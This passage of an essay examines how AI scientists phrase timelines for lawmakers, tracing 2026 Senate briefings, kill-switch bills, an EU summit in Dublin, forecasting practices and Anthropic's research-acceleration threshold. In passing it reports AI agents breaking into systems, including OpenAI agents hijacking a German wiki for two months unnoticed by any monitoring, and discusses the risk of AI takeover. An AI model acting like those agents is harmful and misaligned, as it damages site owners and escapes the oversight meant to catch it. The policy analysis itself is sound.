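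Bengio also told the senators that, by his calculations, the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI appearing by "maybe a factor of 100". An estimate like this bears more directly on policy than any date, because a government weighing the cost of a law needs to know how much the law would reduce the risk. Hardly anyone offers such an estimate, and Bengio didn't explain how he had reached his. Blumenthal didn't ask, although he had raised Amodei's two-year timeline before the hearing had properly begun.

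### Washington, September 2026

On 16 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a private, bipartisan, hour-long briefing on AI for his colleagues. The Next Web's preview listed three speakers: Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. The preview named no senator except Sanders.

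At the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023, senators asked technology executives which rules they could accept. This time nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Sanders said he wanted to discuss "the recent incident" and the extraordinary dangers of AI, and the agenda included a pause in development.

Hinton answered there that lawmakers had little more than a year, the shortest deadline he has given in his own name. He told reporters afterwards that AI would "get out of control unless we do something" and that "we need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit.

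Congress was already unlikely to act that autumn when Hinton spoke. A day earlier, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the three main Senate proposals to move. On the morning of the briefing, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November midterm elections had essentially gone. The House had only that week left before a break that would last until after the elections. The break would take up more than six weeks, about an eighth of the year that Hinton thought Congress had.

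### The kill-switch bills

On the same day, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to go faster by asking the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and votes but fails if a single senator objects. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it off. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy was on Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023, but the transcript doesn't list him among the five senators present when Russell proposed a kill switch.

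Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, then objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He said an open-ended rule might reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

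Paul's offer resembles a minister's request that the scientists come back when they know more. If Hinton was right about the year, a committee that took twelve months to report would have used all of it. Paul's complaint that the bill was too broad was reasonable, but senators could have narrowed it without a study.

Apart from the problem of breadth, an emergency button is useful only if somebody notices that it is time to press it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki for two months and that no monitoring system caught them. Two outside researchers found out by searching the internet.

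The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate House bill from the Kennedy bill that Paul stopped. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it on 16 September among the bills under consideration and described substantive action by Congress as unlikely in the near term.

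The table sets out five of the proposals before Congress that week, as WLRN and Anews describe them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Made public in 2026 | What brings its rules into play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Obernolte, Trahan | July | A developer's revenue and resources; for a suspension, an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | 23 July | Developing advanced AI systems |
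| Ban on superintelligence (planned) | Sanders, Casar | 3 September | AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or dominate people |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (planned) | Gottheimer, Lawler | 9 September | Use of AI agents, under guidelines from a federal standards agency |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | By 15 September | Selling an advanced AI model in the United States |

All five were public before Hinton gave his one-year deadline, so it can't have prompted any of them.

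None of these measures, as described, depends on when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive. A ban on building a certain kind of system works the same way whether that system is one year off or twenty, and companies that can't build it yet lose little by obeying. A legislator who has heard "five to twenty years" can therefore act without deciding which end of the range is more likely.

The rules have to define the system instead, which is also difficult. Sanders and his co-sponsor, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. That includes AI that only matches people, so if the 22% of researchers in the Cybernews poll who think AGI already exists are right, the ban would apply immediately.

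The Frontier Act comes closest to requiring a forecast. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", so somebody would have to decide how soon counts as imminent. A risk "five to twenty years" away would surely not qualify, and a lawyer for the company could argue that a risk one year away doesn't either.

### Dublin, November 2026

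António Costa, the president of the European Council, did not mention an arrival date in his reason for calling EU leaders' first meeting on AI. The Indian Express article *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* quotes his invitation letter, in which he wrote that the "rapid pace of AI development" made a discussion among leaders necessary. He listed the opportunities before the effects on economies and societies.

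Costa sent the letter the week before the summit, so he had already decided on the meeting when Christiano lectured in Toronto. The letter also set the programme. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, was to speak on Europe's competitiveness and independence from foreign suppliers. Hinton would cover society, security and international governance.

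The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* (2026) describes the meeting as an occasion for "open political discussion and strategic reflection". Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*, an AFP report, noted beforehand that nobody expected a major decision. Peace talks over Ukraine had become a second main topic. The lack of a new safety measure on 13 November is therefore very weak evidence of how persuasive Hinton was.

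The leaders' later remarks are better evidence of what they took in. McCurry's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* reports how Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reacted. Martin said that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation and had called Europe the bastion of AI regulation. Martin himself concluded that governments have to get involved when companies design their systems. Von der Leyen spoke of "enormous risks" from "runaway AI". She described a discussion of how to control new models before release, with medicine testing as the comparison.

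Neither of them mentioned eighteen months, ten years or any other period. Either Hinton left out Christiano's forecast when they met, or he gave it and they chose not to repeat it. A politician might well prefer a phrase like "enormous risks", which sets no timetable, because anyone who tells voters that AI could take over within eighteen months has to explain what the government will do in that time.

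According to Martin, Hinton also told the leaders that he was a scientist and not a policy expert. That caution was sensible, since his advice about training radiologists had proved badly wrong, but he still recommended global governance. The leaders could already agree with that recommendation because it reflected well on the AI Act, which they had passed. Von der Leyen recalled that critics had accused the act of stifling innovation and said that the EU now got "a lot of praise" for it.

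Most of the concrete plans from Dublin were about money. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that von der Leyen wanted to "accelerate" the use of AI and put the investment needed for Europe's technological independence at €500 billion or more. She promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next summit, at the end of November. Mensch told the leaders that Europe needed speed, funding and coordination. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wrote that there was "no time to lose", but he meant investment, and he urged Europe to give its AI companies their first big contracts.

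Mensch was not a neutral adviser on the pace of AI development. Boursorama had earlier reported that Mistral did not join American company heads in calling for slower development, and that it saw those calls as a tactic to protect the American lead. The leaders therefore heard from two people who both wanted to move quickly, for opposite reasons. Mistral's case also involved things a government can buy. Von der Leyen could point to seven planned gigafactories, which are large computing centres for AI, and to the 37% of EU businesses that used AI in 2025, a share she could try to raise.

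InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that part of the day was spent on safety. The discussion covered children's rights, election integrity, concentrated market power, cybersecurity, and how the EU's experience with the AI Act could help shape international standards for advanced systems. Costa named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to pursue those standards. Apart from the standards, these topics mostly concern harms that people can already see.

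*EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen and that a social summit later in the year will focus on its effects on society. Twelve weeks is a short gap for the European Council, but it is long relative to the range Christiano gave. He saw a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months of his November lecture, and nearly half of the six months will have passed by the February meeting.

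### Was it the wording?

The bills and Costa's invitation came before the short deadlines, so the deadlines can't have prompted them. Too much else also happened at the same time to conclude that the range produced nothing in 2023 or that short deadlines led to the summit in 2026.

WLRN describes the pressures on Congress in the week of Hinton's briefing. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed with him. The background to these events was the Hugging Face incident, which had already prompted the Stop Rogue AI Act.

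Europe had similar reasons to pay attention. A month before the leaders met, Martin opened a separate AI conference in Dublin. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told the conference that the recent break-ins by AI agents were "early warning shots" and that incidents could become major in the next couple of years. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said there that such incidents undermined trust in AI. Martin could therefore see that something had gone wrong without a forecast from Hinton.

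Alarming events also lead scientists to give short deadlines and lawmakers to pay attention. Hinton shortened his deadline partly because of the Hugging Face incident, which he brought up at the Capitol. Even a complete record of every briefing would therefore show short deadlines and lawmakers' attention increasing together, whether or not the deadlines had any effect of their own.

The reasons politicians gave in public were mostly events. Sanders spoke of the incident, as did Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act. Kennedy warned of recursive self-improvement. These statements are weak evidence of what moved the sponsors, because politicians tend to choose reasons they expect to persuade other people. They may reflect voters' concerns as much as the sponsors' own.

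The lack of a subsequent law is also weak evidence against deadlines. Suppose Congress had a 5% chance of passing a serious AI law in a given year if scientists gave only ranges, and a one-year deadline doubled that chance. Congress would still fail 90% of the time with the deadline, compared with 95% without it, so the deadline could have been very effective even though no law passed. Hawley's remark in 2023 about "zero movement" on the big technology companies suggests that 5% is a fair guess.

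The objections are more informative, because a wide range ought to give opponents an excuse for delay. In 2023, however, Blumenthal, who already wanted regulation, left out the long end of Bengio's range and repeated a horizon shorter than any Bengio had given. This is to be expected if people read a range to suit themselves. A senator who opposed action could have quoted the "decades" just as easily, but Hawley and the other senators who spoke that afternoon also wanted action.

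By September 2026 the public warnings were mostly about short deadlines, and opponents of quick legislation answered them without disputing the dates. Paul said Congress didn't understand the technology well enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson said nobody could rush AI legislation. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", an objection that applies whether the predicted danger is one year away or twenty.

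## What can a scientist say instead of a range or a date?

Opponents of quick AI laws in Washington never disputed Hinton's dates, so better dates might not have changed their minds. Scientists can also publish the whole spread of their probabilities, leave the date out, describe several possible futures, or say what should happen once AI reaches a certain point.

A useful statement is one that events can prove wrong, that a journalist can fit into a headline without distorting it, and that leaves a minister knowing what to do. "Five to twenty years" fits in a headline, but events can prove it wrong only if the speaker adds a percentage, as Bengio did, and the minister still has to choose which end of the range to plan for.

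### Publishing the whole forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo publishes his probabilities year by year. When Toby Ord described them in the Forethought essay of March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Honest journalists could therefore have reported 2028, 2030 or "perhaps not until the 2050s" from the same forecast.

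Ord thinks much of the public argument about timing comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. One expert says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says ten to twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true on Ord's own curve, whose median is 2038.

Ord also explains why a forecaster shouldn't reduce the curve to its median. Most people hear a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will hear it as the middle of a spread. Ord expected this to hurt Kokotajlo's group in 2027, because so many outlets had reported its scenario as a sharp prediction.

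A detailed forecast can be proved wrong much sooner than a range. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. His model also gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that November.

On 5 November METR, a Berkeley non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Five days later, in the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had contributed a factor of 1.7 to the speedup. The group now thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Its members gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better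 than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Kokotajlo's March curve had implied 10 to 27%.

Bengio couldn't have been proved wrong so quickly, because "five to twenty years" doesn't imply anything about the third year. But forecasters who are proved wrong early don't necessarily get the next forecast right. Lifland and colleagues couldn't settle on why their model had failed, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who is himself alarmed, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Ramez Naam is far more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest.

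The press can misreport such forecasts. In January it reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for AI that could code autonomously to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that his median at about that time was late 2029, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032, so the published date was closer to Lifland's. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead tried to correct the record in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the team changed its public model to open with Kokotajlo's assumptions instead of Lifland's.

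By November the team was simplifying its own forecast. It subtitled its update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although the post gave odds as low as 35% for the most capable AI it forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a similar sentence from Kokotajlo, ending "I am scared, sad, and angry." The year and the emotion spread further than the odds.

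Both versions also left out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project had explicitly adopted that condition in August, after admitting that its members had been making different assumptions. If governments heed the warning and impose a pause, the condition makes the forecast impossible to score, but omitting it would make the forecasters look wrong if the pause worked. A scientist who wants the forecast to change policy should therefore state the condition, even though it gives sceptics one more reason to call the forecast unfalsifiable.

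A minister could use a full probability curve to calculate when to start work on a treaty or a law. Few ministers will do that themselves, and ordinary listeners will conclude, like Ord's imagined policymaker, that the expert has no idea when.

### Leaving the date out

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

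The centre kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said a long list of policies would have diluted the message. Naming a year would presumably have driven signatories away, since even Hinton and Bengio gave the same range with very different levels of confidence.

The statement is short enough to fit almost whole in a headline, and it gives no date that could pass and embarrass the people who signed it. However, only extinction could show that it was right, and nothing could show that it was wrong. It says how governments should rank the danger but recommends no particular action. Governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, but they can base their plans on past pandemics.

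Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also decline to name a year. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they think it is easy to predict that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but hard to predict when. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can likewise predict who will win but not which move will end the game.

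Their book passes the third test better than any range because it calls for governments to agree internationally to stop building superintelligence, which doesn't depend on a date. The drawback is that it treats the outcome as almost certain. Hinton's 10 to 20% makes survival likely, whereas "everyone dies" leaves almost no chance of it, and Bengio has warned scientists against claiming that doom is certain. Readers who reject the book's claim about the outcome have no reason left to support the ban. Those who accept it might still ask whether they have two years or thirty.

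Few speakers can leave the date out for long. Someone will ask for one, as a Twitter user did with Hinton, or supply one, as Senator Blumenthal did for the witnesses at his hearing. A scientist who refuses to answer risks having someone else's number attached to the warning, as happened to Hinton in the Danish headline of November 2026.

### Describing several futures

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Bengio, considers three paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its present pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The report calls all three plausible and gives no probabilities.

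This choice is understandable for a document that many governments support. The first edition had the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and a group that size can agree on what is possible much more easily than on how likely it is. But AI progress has to slow down, continue at the same pace or speed up, so nothing that happens by 2030 could prove the report wrong. Three such different outcomes are also hard to put in a headline.

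A minister can use the scenarios to check whether a planned law would work on each path, which stops her from planning only for the one she likes. She can also watch for AI accelerating AI research, which is how the fastest path begins. METR reported nine months later that this was happening at Anthropic.

A list of scenarios can also go out of date while people are still reading it. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that this had happened to the report's first edition, and they began publishing updates between editions. They noted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25% in under a year.

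*AI 2027* tells one story in detail, with numbers, so anyone can compare it with events long before the story ends. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) made that comparison and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

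By July the pace had risen to about 75%. The team also reported that it had wrongly predicted China would merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, and that it had badly misjudged how much the public would be thinking about AI. Then in November, AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic turned out to be five months ahead of the scenario, if METR is right.

By grading their own story, the authors learned early which parts were wrong and gave critics something better to criticize than a title. But most people never saw the grades and knew only the year.

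### Replacing the date with a condition

At the 2024 One Young World summit in Montreal, Bengio told CNBC that AI could concentrate economic, political and military power, possibly within decades. "But if it's five years, we're not ready," he added in the interview, which NBC Philadelphia carried. He explained that nobody has methods to make sure these systems won't harm people or turn against them.

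With this sentence Bengio turned an uncertain forecast into a claim about the present, which someone could disprove today by showing that reliable methods already exist. It also gives a government a reason to fund the missing methods now, whichever end of the range it believes. The sentence is short enough for a headline, but Futurism put it near the end of an article about his claim that some influential people would be happy for machines to replace humanity. Its weakness is the "if", because a minister can agree with the whole sentence and still say that it won't be five years.

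A capability trigger removes this escape because it ties action to something AI systems have measurably done. A rule might require a company to take certain precautions once AI doubles the pace of the company's research, whether that happens in 2026 or 2046. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes such a trigger, and the company said in November 2026 that it had been reached.

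*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach this threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make, or expect to make, two years' worth of normal progress in one. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that gain, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

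In August Anthropic reported that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed about how comfortable the margin was. METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In November Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

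On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. These statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall rate of progress.

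An outsider can't check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the company about when precautions become most important.

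Anthropic also writes the rule and can change it. Under its earlier policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this commitment with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw no sense in binding themselves while competitors raced ahead. In April, Anthropic (2026) reworded its definition of the AI research threshold and said this did not significantly change the policy. By July, the company was using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

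Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't stop anything. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap. These include recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that Anthropic planned to have taken serious steps of this kind by the time it reached the threshold. When it announced that it had reached the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

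The trigger has some value. Anthropic could have waited for more data, but it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, shortly before selling shares to the public. Securities law may have encouraged this honesty, since a company that omits a known risk from a share offering can end up in court. This suggests that legislation could improve the idea. A legislature could set the threshold, give independent evaluators the unredacted data, and fix the consequence in advance, without anyone having to predict a year.

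Even a well-designed trigger works only for precautions that take effect quickly. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the superhuman researcher could arrive within about a year of Anthropic's announcement. If a government waited for the trigger before opening talks on a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate, the treaty would come about seven years after the superhuman researcher.

### "Five to twenty years", rewritten

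A scientist can start by naming an event that people would recognise if it happened. Anthropic once predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and before assessing the claim, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term precisely enough for the prediction to be proved true or false. It then put the chance of the prediction coming true at around 6%. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but wished it had included intermediate predictions.

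A scientist can also say what evidence would change the dates. The AI Futures Project's August update gives an example. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers work twice as fast as normal, a gain of 1, and that this gain was doubling every five months. He thought AI could replace a company's programmers altogether when they were working 20 times as fast as normal, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain turned out to double every eight months, the date would move to mid-2029. Anyone who measures programmers' speed can therefore check his forecast and work out how far the date should move.

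A scientist who held Bengio's beliefs in August 2023 could have put them like this:

> "I think there is a 90% chance that AI will first match experienced professionals at nearly all office work between August 2028 and August 2043. There is about a 5% chance that it happens sooner, and we wouldn't be ready if it did. I'll bring these dates forward if AI doubles the speed of AI research, and push them back if in 2028 AI still can't finish a week's work unaided."

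A written version could define "nearly all office work" by occupation, task and cost, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, so that the forecast wouldn't depend on what each listener means by human-level AI. The calendar years keep the range from moving forward as time passes, because anyone who repeated the statement in 2025 would have to repeat 2028 or admit to a change.

A scientist who gave a 5% chance of AI arriving before 2028 would have some protection if it arrived in 2027. The estimate would also give a minister a reason not to treat the years before 2028 as safe, which she might do after hearing "five to twenty years".

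The promise to revise might help most. Under that promise, METR's November estimate would have called for a new forecast, even allowing for the arguments over the evidence. Hinton had made no such promise, so reporters that month could only guess whether he had changed his mind because of Christiano's forecasts. Reporters would also find it harder to present a revision as a missed deadline if the speaker had promised it years earlier.

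The rewritten version is much longer, which is a serious drawback. An editor would probably cut it to "AI to match office workers by 2028", which keeps only the early end of the range, or to "5% chance", which sounds reassuring. Adding a best guess, such as 2033, might make people trust the range more, judging by the British experiment on unemployment figures. But Ord's point about named years suggests that 2033 would become the headline and then be treated as a deadline. The best guess is probably not worth that risk in an interview, though it belongs in anything the scientist writes.

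Hinton couldn't honestly have joined in, because he was much less confident than Bengio. Two precise statements would have exposed their disagreement and lost them some trust. The vague range avoided that, but it gave listeners less information than they had a right to.

A government still can't tell from the statement which measure to begin. The scientist could add that work on a treaty likely to take eight years should start at once, but how long treaties take is a question for diplomats. Hinton has particular reason to ask diplomats first, given his advice about training radiologists.
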